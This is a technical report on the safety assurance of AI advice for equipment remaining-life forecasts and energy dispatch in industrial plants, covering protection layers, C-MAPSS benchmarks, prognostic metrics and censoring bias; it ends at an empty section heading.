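# Safety Assurance of AI Advice on Equipment Life and Energy Schedules in Industrial Plants

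## What do these systems do in a plant, and what stands between their errors and an accident?

Refineries, steelworks, chemical plants and power stations use artificial intelligence to forecast how long equipment will last and to recommend when to make, buy, store or burn energy. The software usually does not control the machinery directly, and a person reads its advice on a screen and decides what to do. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that this arrangement is safe enough to rely on. It starts by establishing how the advice is used and what else in the plant would prevent an accident if the advice were wrong.

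Maintenance advice depends on an estimate of remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of operating cycles left before equipment can no longer do its job safely or adequately. Overestimating RUL risks a failure in service, and underestimating it wastes usable life because a crew replaces a sound part. Energy advice concerns energy dispatch, which means deciding which generators, boilers, energy stores, fuels and loads to use, when, and at what level.

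### A compressor bearing and a steelworks' gas

One example is a refinery gas compressor whose shaft turns on rolling bearings, which are steel balls or rollers held between two rings. A sensor on the bearing housing measures vibration, and the plant's historian, a database of time-stamped measurements from across the site, stores the readings. A model uses the recent readings to estimate the bearing's remaining life, for example sixty days, ideally with a range. The estimate appears on a screen in the maintenance office. An engineer weighs it against the stock of spare parts and the date of the next planned shutdown, then either orders the job or lets the compressor run on. Both decisions have physical consequences, and letting the compressor run is the dangerous one if the model has overestimated the bearing's remaining life.

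The modelling step can rely on very little data. In *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings*, Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues (2026) first modelled the machine's vibration during an early period when every component was healthy. They then trained a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers an unseen condition (here, wear) from measurements, on two bearings that had run until they failed. They tested it on a third bearing of the same type, whose vibration and lifetime differed markedly from those of the first two, and judged the estimates adequate but conservative. This result is encouraging for a feasibility study, but it is far from showing that the method would work on a compressor in service.

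In a steelworks, the coke ovens, blast furnaces and converters (vessels where oxygen is blown into molten iron to make steel) give off gas that the site can burn as fuel. Converter gas comes in bursts (*Optimizing integrated steelworks process off-gas distribution*, 2022), so supply and demand rarely match. The plant stores surplus gas in a gasholder, a large tank whose volume rises and falls with its contents, or burns it off in a flare. It buys natural gas to cover a shortage.

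Machado, Farah and colleagues (2026), in *Real Case of Optimization in the Recovery and Use of Steelmaking Gases*, describe an AI tool for this job at an integrated steelworks in Rio de Janeiro. They work for the supplier and the plant, so they have a stake in the tool, but their account is unusually complete. The tool takes measurements and production plans from the plant's automation and information systems. Machine-learning models forecast how much gas each furnace will produce and how much each consumer will burn. The team built these models from about six months of past data where that much existed. A simulation then calculates the gasholder levels by adding the gas coming in to the current level and subtracting the gas going out.

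An optimiser tests possible decisions in the simulation. It can vary when each converter starts and stops sending gas to the holder, how much converter gas goes into the fuel mix for the blast furnace area, and how much power the gas turbines generate. It must reject any plan that would take a holder outside its minimum and maximum safety levels, overload a pipe or change the quality of the fuel abruptly. The resulting plan appears on a dashboard, where operators in the utilities and steelmaking areas decide whether to carry it out. The tool repeats the search as it updates its forecasts.

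The time available to check the system's advice differs between the two examples. An engineer may have weeks to question a bearing-life estimate and can order an extra inspection, but a gas operator has to act while the converter is still blowing.

### Where the advice sits

Both systems run in advisory mode, meaning the AI recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. In a closed loop, the AI's output changes the plant without a person approving each change. The steelworks tool would be closed loop if it wrote its chosen gas limit straight into the mixing station's controller, even with an operator watching.

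Plants usually start by using these systems in advisory mode. The trade magazine POWER reported from an industry conference in March 2026 that Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric, an automation supplier, recommends starting with advice that engineers review, then letting the system take over one control loop at a time. Cody Falcon of ABB, another supplier, put roughly 80% of the company's clients at level one or two on a scale from zero (full manual control) to five (a plant that operates with nobody present). These are vendors' statements about their own customers, but they are consistent with official advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with other US agencies and agencies in six other countries, tells plant owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in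 the loop.

Engineers describe the position of such software with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's devices and networks into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the business offices at the top. Applied to the two examples, it looks like this:

| Level | What sits there | Compressor | Steelworks gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Vibration sensor on the bearing | Flow meters, holder level gauge, gas valves |
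| 1 | Local controllers | Compressor speed controller | Controller of a gas-mixing valve |
| 2 | Supervision of one process area | Operator's screen and alarms | Operator's screen and alarms |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including historians | Bearing-life forecast | Gas forecast and dispatch recommendation |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Maintenance budget, spare parts | Fuel purchases, power sales |

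CISA places predictive maintenance and support for operators' decisions at Level 3, above the controllers. The boundary is loose, since a model that flags an early anomaly to an operator may sit at Level 2. Fuji Electric (2018) similarly separates the information network from the control network in its diagram of a steelworks energy centre. CISA also favours designs in which the plant network pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing access to that network.

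Network separation from the controllers limits what a software fault or an intruder can do directly. It protects much less against a bad recommendation, because a person who accepts one can apply it to the plant despite the separation. In a six-hour test at the Rio de Janeiro plant, operators strictly followed the tool's recommendations. The system was nominally advisory, but through the operators its output reached the valves about as surely as it would have in a closed loop.

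### The layers of protection

Engineers give a well-designed plant several layers of protection, each of which should work even when another has failed, so that safety does not depend on any one person or device being right. The first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, places these layers around the process (IEC, 2003).

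When a gasholder fills too fast, the basic process control system, the ordinary automation that runs the plant, should throttle the inflow or send gas to the flare. If the level keeps rising, an alarm sounds and an operator intervenes. If that fails too and the level crosses a set limit, a safety instrumented system uses its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches to bring the plant to a safe state. Mechanical protection, such as a relief valve, works without a computer. Other measures, such as containment walls and evacuation, limit the damage once gas or liquid has escaped.

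Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. The inverse is its risk reduction factor, so a layer that fails one time in a hundred reduces risk by a factor of 100. IEC allows an ordinary control system a factor below 10 unless the plant builds it to the safety standard, partly because a control fault may have caused the problem. For operators, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that a person in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and allows one in a hundred only where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

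Safety instrumented systems carry the heavier burden. The safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliably a safety function must work, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. For functions that act only when something goes wrong, the grades are:

| Grade | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
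| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

IEC says single SIL 4 functions are rare in the process industry and tells designers to avoid them where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and harder to maintain for decades. A SIL rating applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a better computer can't make up for an unreliable valve. In a worked example from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Instrumented Systems Used in Safety Significant and Hazardous Processes Design Guidance* (2014), the sensors and logic have a failure probability of 0.002 and the valve 0.005. The total, 0.007, is below the SIL 2 limit of 0.01.

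Most of the protection comes from having several independent layers, because the chance that they all fail together is the product of their separate chances of failing. IEC does not allow a plant to assume that its ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. Suppose it fails that often, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and a safety system that only just meets SIL 2 fails to act one time in a hundred when needed. All three then fail together about once in 11,000 years. This figure holds only if the failures are unrelated, so IEC requires designers to look for common causes, which are single events that could disable several layers at once.

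The steelworks optimiser also applies the holder's limits, but within a calculation that depends on its own forecasts. During the six-hour test, the predicted level of the converter-gas holder had an average percentage error of 9.6%, against 2.4% on historical data. Machado and colleagues attribute the larger error to instabilities in the system that synchronises the steelmaking batches. Root mean squared error, however, improved from 5.8% to 3.4%. A limit inside an optimiser is good practice, but it cannot replace a level switch that works whether or not the forecast is right.

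### How advice does harm without touching a control

If the compressor has a vibration trip, an overestimate of bearing life may cause only a sudden stop and a costly repair. Other damage produces no signal for an automatic system to react to. A corroding pipe, for example, can carry normal flow at normal pressure and temperature until it splits. The protection against this is inspection, which the life forecast itself helps to schedule.

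The August 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, shows what this kind of failure looks like, although it involved no AI. A pipe in a crude oil unit ruptured and released a cloud of flammable vapour, which ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) *Status Change Summary* records that the cloud engulfed nineteen employees, who escaped, and that about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks. The cause was sulfidation corrosion, in which sulfur compounds in hot oil eat away at steel. The CSB explained that the speed of this corrosion depends on the sulfur in the oil, the temperature and the silicon in the steel, so neighbouring pieces of pipe can thin at different rates.

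According to Chevron's account in Inspectioneering Journal (2012), the company regularly inspected the line at many points and had added more after a maintenance shutdown, but it had not inspected the component that failed, which was less than five feet long. A life model given the same readings would also have had no data on that component, and would probably have returned a reassuring estimate for the line as a whole. Chevron staff who understood sulfidation made at least six recommendations in ten years to inspect the piping more or upgrade its metal, according to ISHN's *Chevron could have prevented Richmond refinery accident*, a trade-press account of the board's draft report. A confident forecast of long remaining life would have been a reason not to follow those recommendations.

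Advice can also weaken several layers of protection at once. Plants do much of their inspection and testing during planned shutdowns. If a forecast of healthy bearings persuades managers to put off a shutdown by a year, the crew may also put off testing the safety valves, calibrating the sensors behind the alarms and measuring pipe walls, even though the bearing model covers none of these. HSE warns that where a safety system has little ability to detect its own faults, its integrity depends critically on the interval between proof tests, the periodic checks that uncover hidden failures. For a single device whose hidden faults arise at a steady rate λ and which is tested every T hours, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2, so doubling the interval roughly doubles the probability.

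In the earlier calculation, postponing a shutdown could raise the safety system's chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in fifty. If more worn equipment also doubles the number of upsets, the expected time between accidents falls from 11,000 years to fewer than 3,000. No alarm sounds as the risk rises, and each layer still looks intact on the drawing.

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), by Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, includes this indirect influence in safety analysis. In their scheme, an AI can itself be a safety barrier, for example by shutting equipment down, or it can affect how well other barriers perform, including tasks that people carry out. Both advisory systems here are of the second kind. Ringstad and colleagues also object that much current thinking treats the human operator as the ultimate barrier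 and assumes that effective oversight is possible, which needs to be shown with evidence.

### Safety harm and economic loss

Replacing a bearing too early or flaring converter gas costs money, and flaring also adds emissions. A bearing that breaks up and lets gas escape, or a gas holder pushed past its limit, can kill people. In August 2025, a release of coke oven gas exploded at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania, killing two people and injuring eleven, though AI was not involved. Workers were trying to close and reopen an isolation valve during maintenance, according to Plant Services' *U.S. Steel reports $52.5 million in property damage after fatal explosion*. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2026) attributes the accident to an improvised procedure, the poor siting of buildings and weak safety management.

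Most published results for these systems measure economic benefits. The main result from Rio de Janeiro is a 17% cut in natural gas use at the mixing station during a six-hour test, compared with an adjacent period. Machado and colleagues also report emissions and forecast errors, but not how often a recommendation would have brought a holder close to its limit. *Remaining useful life prediction of rolling bearings* (2024) presents the benefits mainly as less downtime, smaller losses, more efficient maintenance and better reliability. At the conference covered by POWER, Schneider Electric's Wafi said that an oil company had used the firm's AI to cut process trips in a separation unit by 25%. Fewer trips mean more production and may also mean fewer dangerous upsets, but a count of trips alone cannot establish that.

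CISA's official guidance includes a fictional business case for an AI that should detect generator failures 30 days ahead. Its measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The only risk listed is that the plant might replace equipment too early, which could happen if the AI underestimates the equipment's remaining life. Even this example omits the risk that the AI overestimates remaining life and misses a failure.

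## How is remaining useful life estimated, and how is an estimate scored?

How a life forecast can go wrong depends on how the model produces it, and the usual scores weight some errors more heavily than others. Every method begins with a definition of failure. *Prognostic Performance Metrics* (Goebel, Saxena and colleagues, 2011) explains that in safety-critical equipment this is often a limit well short of a breakdown. For example, an engineer may retire a compressor bearing once its vibration passes a set level, even though it still turns. The bearing's remaining useful life (RUL) is the time left until its vibration reaches that level, which depends on how hard the plant runs the compressor. Future loads are uncertain, so every estimate rests partly on an assumption about them.

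### Models of damage and of age

A physical damage model calculates how a known kind of damage grows. For a fatigue crack in a steel shaft, engineers commonly use Paris's law:

growth per load cycle = C × (ΔK)^m

Here ΔK measures how much each load cycle stresses the tip of the crack, and C and m are constants that laboratories measure for each material. The engineer measures the crack, calculates its growth over the next load cycle, adds that growth to its length, and repeats the calculation until the crack reaches a critical length. The RUL is the number of load cycles this takes.

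This method needs hardly any records of past failures, but it needs the right damage mechanism, a measurement of the present damage and a forecast of the loads. The exponent m is about 3 for many steels, so a load 10% heavier than forecast makes the crack grow 33% faster and shortens the remaining life by about a quarter. A life estimate based on last year's production rate becomes too long when the plant raises its output. The model also fails where nobody has inspected the part, as with the pipe component that split at Richmond.

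To build a statistical degradation model, which needs no formula for the damage, engineers combine sensor readings into a health index, a single number that tracks wear. They then fit a trend to the index's past values and extend it to a failure threshold. A common choice is the Wiener process, in which the index rises at an average rate μ with random fluctuations scaled by σ. If the index is a distance D from the threshold, the mean time to reach it is D/μ and the variance is Dσ²/μ³.

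Suppose a bearing's vibration is 3 millimetres per second below its limit and rises by an average of 0.05 a day, with σ equal to 0.2. The mean remaining life is 60 days, but the standard deviation is about 31 days, and the vibration has roughly a one-in-eight chance of reaching the limit within 30 days. An engineer who sees only the mean cannot know this. For damage that cannot reverse, such as corrosion, statisticians often prefer the gamma process, in which the index can only rise.

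These models need repeated measurements of the machine, and preferably some from similar machines that failed, to set a realistic threshold. They become unreliable when wear speeds up after the period used to fit the trend. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, note that a poor index can also bias the life estimate, even when the rest of the model is sound. The standard checks on an index may not catch this. Thil, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life*, compared five indicators on simulated engines with two fault modes. The indicator with the lowest "prognosability", a standard measure of an indicator's value for prediction, gave the most accurate life estimates.

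Survival models use the ages at which machines failed. They can also use censored records, which end before failure. For example, if a crew replaced a working bearing after 400 days, its life would have been longer than 400 days. In the widely used Weibull model, the chance that a machine survives to age t is exp(−(t/η)^β), where η sets the typical life and a β above 1 means that the risk of failure rises with age. With η at 1,000 days and β at 2, a new bearing has a 96% chance of lasting 200 days, and one that has run for 500 days has a 79% chance of lasting another 200.

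A model based only on age gives the same estimate for every bearing of the same age, even one that is wearing out fast. Proportional hazards models also use readings such as temperature, which raise or lower the estimated risk of failure by a multiplying factor. Standard survival models assume that replacement is unrelated to the machine's condition. If crews tend to replace the bearings that sound worst, the model treats those bearings as if they would have lasted as long as the others, and so overestimates life.

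### Models trained on sensor histories

Neural networks and tree ensembles learn the link between sensor readings and remaining life from examples. The developer starts with run-to-failure data, which are records that continue until the equipment fails. The developer cuts each record into overlapping windows, each holding perhaps 30 or 40 consecutive readings from every sensor, and labels each window with the time left until failure. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its predictions come close to the labels. In service, the network takes the newest window from a running machine and estimates the machine's remaining life.

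The main designs differ in how they process the window. A convolutional network slides small filters along the readings to pick out short patterns. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the readings in order and carries information forward. A Transformer compares all of them with one another. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or XGBoost, combines many decision trees and often works from summary figures instead of raw readings. Another approach searches a library of whole run-to-failure records for those that most resemble the machine's recent history. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) describes how a method of this kind won a forecasting competition in 2008.

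None of these methods needs a theory of the damage, but they all need data from many failures. Counting windows can overstate the amount of data, because windows from the same machine are very similar. A hundred failed engines may yield nearly 18,000 training examples, but these still represent only a hundred failures. The trained model also has no basis for an estimate when the plant runs in a way its training examples did not cover, and the relationship it learned between readings and remaining life stays fixed until someone retrains it.

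It is also hard to tell why a network gave a particular answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained the same LSTM twice from different random starting points and used a standard technique, Integrated Gradients, to rank the readings by their influence on each estimate. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.63. An engineer who uses such a ranking to choose which part to inspect could therefore get different advice after routine retraining.

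### NASA's simulated engines

Companies rarely let equipment fail and rarely publish the records when it does, so researchers mostly compare methods on simulated data. The standard set is C-MAPSS, named after NASA's Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation, a computer model of a large turbofan aircraft engine. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2008), by Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, describes how they made the data. Each engine began with a random amount of wear, and its flow and efficiency then declined at an exponential rate. The simulation calculated several operating margins and counted the engine as failed when the smallest reached zero.

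The data contain 21 sensor readings and three operational settings for each cycle, which corresponds roughly to a flight. Training records run to failure. Each test record stops at some earlier point, where the model must give a single estimate of the cycles left. There are four subsets, and Hossain, Seyam and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life*, list the shortest and longest engine lives in each:

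| Subset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Fault modes | Lives of training engines, in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 (compressor) | 128–362 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 (compressor) | 128–378 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 (compressor, fan) | 145–525 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 (compressor, fan) | 128–543 |

The operating conditions are combinations of altitude, speed and throttle. In FD002 and FD004, engines move between six of them, so their readings jump for reasons unrelated to wear, much as a compressor's readings do when a refinery changes its load. These two subsets are therefore closer to plant conditions, but researchers have favoured FD001, the easiest subset. Of the forty publications that Ramasso and Saxena reviewed, 22 used FD001 and at most four used any one of the others. The preference continues in recent work such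 as *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026), which covers only FD001 to limit costs.

A major advantage of simulation is that the true life of every engine is known exactly. However, all the damage follows one general pattern set by the simulation, so a good result is only weak evidence that a method would work in a real plant.

### What the 125-cycle cap hides

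Most studies cap the training target at 125 cycles, so the label is the true remaining life or 125, whichever is smaller. The usual reason is that a healthy engine shows few signs of how long it will last. *Hybrid quantum recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prediction* (2025) bases the cap on the shortest life in the training data, 128 cycles. It also gives the example of an engine that fails after 287 cycles. The label stays at 125 for the first 162 cycles, more than half the engine's life, while the true remaining life falls from 287 to 125.

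A model trained this way cannot distinguish an engine with 130 cycles left from one with 280. This matters little for deciding whether to act now, but it is a significant problem for planners who set the date of a plant's next shutdown a year ahead and need to know which machines will last until then.

The cap can also make a model's score misleadingly good. Thil and colleagues note that C-MAPSS studies follow different protocols and that some clip values above 125. If researchers also clip the true lives of the test engines, an estimate of 125 for an engine with 145 cycles left counts as perfect, even though it is 20 cycles too low. The cap also makes large overestimates rarer, because a model that never predicts more than 125 cannot overestimate an engine with 100 cycles left by more than 25. The winner of the 2008 competition limited its estimates for this reason. For the final round,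 the organisers changed the distribution of engine lives, partly to expose methods that relied on such a limit.

Moving the cap redefines the target, so it changes the results even if the model stays the same. The usual measure of accuracy is root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error across engines. It is expressed in cycles, and squaring gives large errors more weight. In *CruiseBench*, Cheng and Miao (2026) tested three caps on N-CMAPSS, a newer simulated dataset introduced in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset Under Real Flight Conditions* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020). On one group of engines, lowering the cap from 46 cycles to 34 cut the RMSE of the same type of network by a third, from 2.66 to 1.76.

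Cheng and Miao conclude that results with different caps should not be ranked together, but caps vary between studies. For example, *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) uses a cap of 130 cycles on C-MAPSS. The ranking of methods can also depend on which part of the flight the data come from. In *CruiseBench*, one of the two best networks had a lower average RMSE than the other on readings from level cruising only (3.46 against 3.89), but a higher one on readings from whole flights (3.00 against 2.95).

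### Recent results

The lowest errors in recent work come from combining several models. Hossain and colleagues kept the 14 sensors whose readings change, used windows of 40 cycles and capped the target at 125 cycles. They trained an LSTM, a convolutional network and two hybrids. They split the training data into five parts and had each network predict the part it had not trained on. They then trained XGBoost on these predictions to weight the four networks. The combined model's RMSE on FD001 was 9.99 cycles, compared with 12.93 for the best single network.

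*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (Sharma, 2025) describes a network that predicts both a remaining life and a variance. To improve accuracy near failure, training gives errors 2.5 times the normal weight when fewer than 30 cycles remain. *Novel Metrics to Evaluate Probabilistic Remaining Useful Life Prognostics* (de Pater and Mitici, 2022) obtains a range of estimates from a convolutional network by repeating each prediction many times, each time with a random selection of neurons switched off.

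These are the RMSE figures, in cycles, for four studies that all used the 125-cycle cap:

| Study | Method | FD001 | FD002 | FD003 | FD004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Four networks combined by XGBoost | 9.99 | – | 8.61 | – |
| de Pater and Mitici | Convolutional network, repeated predictions | 12.76 | 14.74 | 11.89 | 18.03 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Small LSTM | 15.54 | 17.90 | 13.67 | 20.43 |
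| Sharma, best run | Hybrid network with variance | 16.22 | 19.29 | 16.84 | 19.98 |

On FD001, Sharma's model has the largest overall error of the four, but its error is only 5.14 cycles for engines with 30 or fewer cycles left, compared with 18.95 for those with more than 80. Without the extra weight in training, the error near failure rises to 7.89 cycles. The other three studies give no separate figure for engines near failure, so the table does not show which model would be safest for deciding on urgent repairs. Sharma also tested a rule of servicing any engine with a predicted remaining life of 30 cycles or less. The rule flagged 24 of the 25 engines that needed service and raised three false alarms.

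For industrial plants, the more useful advance may be learning from incomplete records. As long as an engine survives, its remaining life should equal one cycle plus its remaining life at the next cycle. Yan and colleagues trained a network so that its estimates for neighbouring windows fit this relation, which let it learn even from fragments that stop long before failure. Trained on a tenth of the available fragments from FD002, the network had an average error of 26% of an engine's life, compared with 63% for an otherwise identical network that could learn only from fragments ending in failure. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the team used error on the test engines to choose the final settings.

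### NASA's asymmetric score

RMSE treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad. The organisers of the 2008 competition wanted a score that reflected the principle, stated in NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge*, that it is better to predict failure too soon than too late. The rules that PHM Challenge (2008) published define d as predicted life minus true life and give each engine a penalty:

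- exp(−d/13) − 1 when d is negative (an underestimate)
- exp(d/10) − 1 otherwise

The score is the sum of the penalties over all engines, and lower is better.

| Size of error, in cycles | Penalty if the estimate is too low | Penalty if it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 45.8 | 147.4 |

Because the penalty grows exponentially with the error, one engine can account for much of the total. An overestimate of 50 cycles adds as much penalty as 23 overestimates of 20 cycles. In the results of de Pater and Mitici, one FD001 engine with 77 cycles left received a mean estimate of 114.5. That error added 41.6 points, about 15% of the total for a hundred engines. The largest overestimate in Sharma's test was 50.3 cycles, which would add about 152 points.

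Two models with almost the same RMSE can therefore have very different NASA scores. On FD001, Nguyen and colleagues measured an RMSE of 15.5 for their LSTM and 16.1 for a Transformer, but the NASA scores were 436 and 807. In the competition's test round, the entry with the seventh-best NASA score had the largest mean squared error of the top ten.

The score is a sum, so it also grows with the number of engines. The LSTM's total score was about four times as high on FD002 (1,845) as on FD001 (436), but its average scores per engine were 7.1 and 4.4.

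The score has two weaknesses as a measure of safety. For small errors, it penalizes an overestimate only about 1.3 times as much as an underestimate, but a bearing that breaks up in service can cost far more than one replaced early. The penalty also doesn't depend on how much life is left. Overestimating by 20 cycles adds 6.4 points whether the engine has 100 cycles left, which leaves time to correct the forecast, or only 10, in which case it may fail before anyone acts. Metrics based on a plant's own maintenance costs can account for both.

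### Scoring forecasts over time and as ranges

A plant receives a new forecast every day or every hour, so it matters how early the forecasts become reliable. Goebel and colleagues define two measures of this. One is the prognostic horizon, which is how long before the end of life a forecast first comes within a permitted error of the true date. Suppose a pump fails on day 200 and the permitted error is ten days. If the forecast failure date first comes within ten days of the truth on day 140, the horizon is 60 days, which is long enough to order a spare that takes 45 days to arrive. However, the definition counts only the first forecast within the permitted error, and later forecasts may fall outside it again.

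Alpha-lambda accuracy tests whether a forecast is within a fraction α of the true remaining life at a chosen fraction λ of the time between the first forecast and the failure. If forecasts for the same pump begin on day 100 and λ is 0.5, the test falls on day 150, when 50 days remain. With α at 0.2, the estimate must be between 40 and 60 days. On day 190 it must be between 8 and 12 days, because the allowed error shrinks as failure approaches.

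Both measures require a series of forecasts for a machine whose failure date is known. The C-MAPSS test sets allow only one forecast per engine, so neither measure works on them, though researchers can apply both to training engines they hold back. This limit may help explain why RMSE and the NASA score remain common. *Metrics for Evaluating Performance of Prognostics Techniques* (2008), an early NASA survey, criticized researchers for choosing metrics largely for convenience.

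Other measures apply when the model gives a probability for every possible life instead of a single number. The continuous ranked probability score compares F(x), the forecast probability that the life is x or less, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true life y. It squares the gap between the two and adds it up over all values of x. For a forecast that consists of a single number, this equals the absolute error. De Pater and Mitici propose a weighted version:

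(2 − β) × ∫ F(x)² dx for x below y, plus β × ∫ (1 − F(x))² dx for x above y

The first integral measures the probability the forecast placed below the true remaining life, and the second measures the probability it placed above. In their examples β is 1.5, so overestimates count three times as much as underestimates. This weighting can change which forecast scores better. One engine had 26 cycles left and a mean estimate of 29, and another had 82 left and a mean estimate of 78.8. Lower scores are better, and the first engine's forecast had the better unweighted score, 2.96 against 3.49. The second engine's forecast had the better weighted score, 2.68 against 3.72, because its estimate was too low rather than too high.

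A reliability diagram shows whether a model's stated probabilities match how often its prediction intervals contain the true value. For each stated probability from 0 to 100%, it plots coverage, the share of engines whose true remaining life fell inside the interval for that probability. A perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line. Points below the line mean that the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident.

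De Pater and Mitici found that their 95% intervals contained the true remaining life of 95% of engines on FD001 but only 81% on FD004, the hardest subset. The intervals were slightly narrower on FD004, averaging 44 cycles against 48 on FD001, although the estimates were less accurate. The diagram does not show whether the misses were overestimates or underestimates, so anyone preparing a safety case would have to count the two separately. Conformal methods, which adjust intervals using past errors, are one way to correct poor coverage.

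### How the ranking changes with the metric

An invented example shows how much the choice of metric matters. Ten machines each have 50 cycles left and are halfway between their first forecast and failure. Model A predicts 54 cycles for nine of them and 95 for the tenth. Model B predicts 32 cycles for all ten.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 14.7 | 18.0 | A |
| Alpha-lambda accuracy (α = 0.2, λ = 0.5) | 9 of 10 pass | 0 of 10 pass | A |
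| NASA score | 93 | 30 | B |
| Weighted continuous ranked probability score (β = 1.5) | 12.2 | 9.0 | B |

Model A is much more accurate than Model B for nine machines, but its one large overestimate accounts for 89 of its 93 NASA points. Model B underestimates every machine's remaining life by the same amount, which is safer than overestimating it.

Suppose the next planned shutdown is 60 cycles away and the crew immediately replaces any machine with a forecast below 60. Under Model A, the crew replaces nine machines and leaves the tenth, which fails in service. Under Model B, it replaces all ten and nothing fails. If the shutdown is only 40 cycles away and the crew uses 40 as its limit, all ten machines would last until then. The crew replaces none of them under Model A, but replaces all ten unnecessarily under Model B. None of the four metrics accounts for the shutdown date.

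## How can a life estimate be validated when plants rarely let equipment fail?

All four metrics compare a forecast with the machine's true remaining life, which operators of a well-run plant seldom learn. If a crew replaces the compressor bearing on day 400 because a model predicted failure around day 430, nobody can say afterwards whether the old bearing would have lasted until day 410 or day 900. Forecasts for energy dispatch are easier to check because operators know the true gas production or demand within hours.

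*RULSurv* (Lillelund, Pannullo and colleagues, 2024) cites figures from the bearing maker SKF that about 90% of industrial bearings outlast the equipment around them and that crews replace only about 0.5% because of failure. At that rate, a company would have to follow 6,000 bearings to see 30 failures. In Ferreira, Simola and Kopustinskas's *Advances in Reliability, Risk and Safety Analysis with Big Data* (2020), a volume of seminar papers, Olga Fink of ETH Zürich notes that collecting data for longer covers more operating conditions but delays the start of monitoring, often by more than a plant will accept.

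### How replaced parts bias a model

Suppose a plant has ten bearings. Three fail, on days 150, 250 and 350. The crew replaces the other seven on day 400 while they still work, so those seven records are censored. An analyst who drops them gets an average life of 250 days, and one who counts each replacement as a failure gets 355 days. Both figures are too low, because all seven bearings would have run past day 400.

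The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool of survival analysis, correctly uses the censored records. For each failure, it calculates the share of bearings running just beforehand that survived, then multiplies these shares together. Here 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 gives a 70% chance of lasting 400 days. The estimator gives no figure beyond day 400 because the plant has no data there, so any longer forecast depends on an assumed curve. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) uses this correction for machines that a plant replaces in groups, because learning only from failures can lead the plant to replace them too often.

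Replacing parts too often may make life estimates less reliable, because the bearings that fail despite maintenance may not be typical. If crews catch slow wear but miss sudden seizures, a model trained only on failures learns mostly from seizures and has little basis for forecasting wear.

The bias can also be dangerous, making equipment appear to last longer than it does. Suppose that on day 200 the crew had pulled the four loudest bearings, each with only days left, and that three others failed on days 150, 250 and 350 as before. Three bearings are still running on day 400. Kaplan–Meier assumes that the four pulled bearings were as likely to last as those left running, so it gives 9/10 × 4/5 × 3/4, a 54% chance of lasting 400 days. The true figure is 30%, which is what counting the replacements as failures would have given. Because the dates alone cannot show which assumption is right,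 the maintenance log has to record why the crew removed each part and what condition it was in.

Lillelund and colleagues tested how much accounting for censoring improves predictions, using five laboratory bearings under heavy load and cutting a quarter of the records short at random. A linear model that could not account for censoring had an average error of 18.5 minutes. A linear survival model reduced this to 14.7 minutes, and a survival version of the random forest reduced it to 12.6. Random censoring is easier to handle than censoring in real plants, where crews choose which parts to remove. The models predicted when damage would begin rather than when the bearing would break down. The start of damage is easier to label but less useful for deciding how long a damaged bearing can run.

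Bearings show most of their wear late in life, so even a correct method cannot recover the information missing from records that stop early. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) models bearing wear as damage that grows with the cube of running time. In that model, records that stop halfway through life contain about 3% of the information in full records, so a developer needs at least 32 times as many of them. For records that stop at 60% of life, the multiple is 13.

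### Tests that flatter a model

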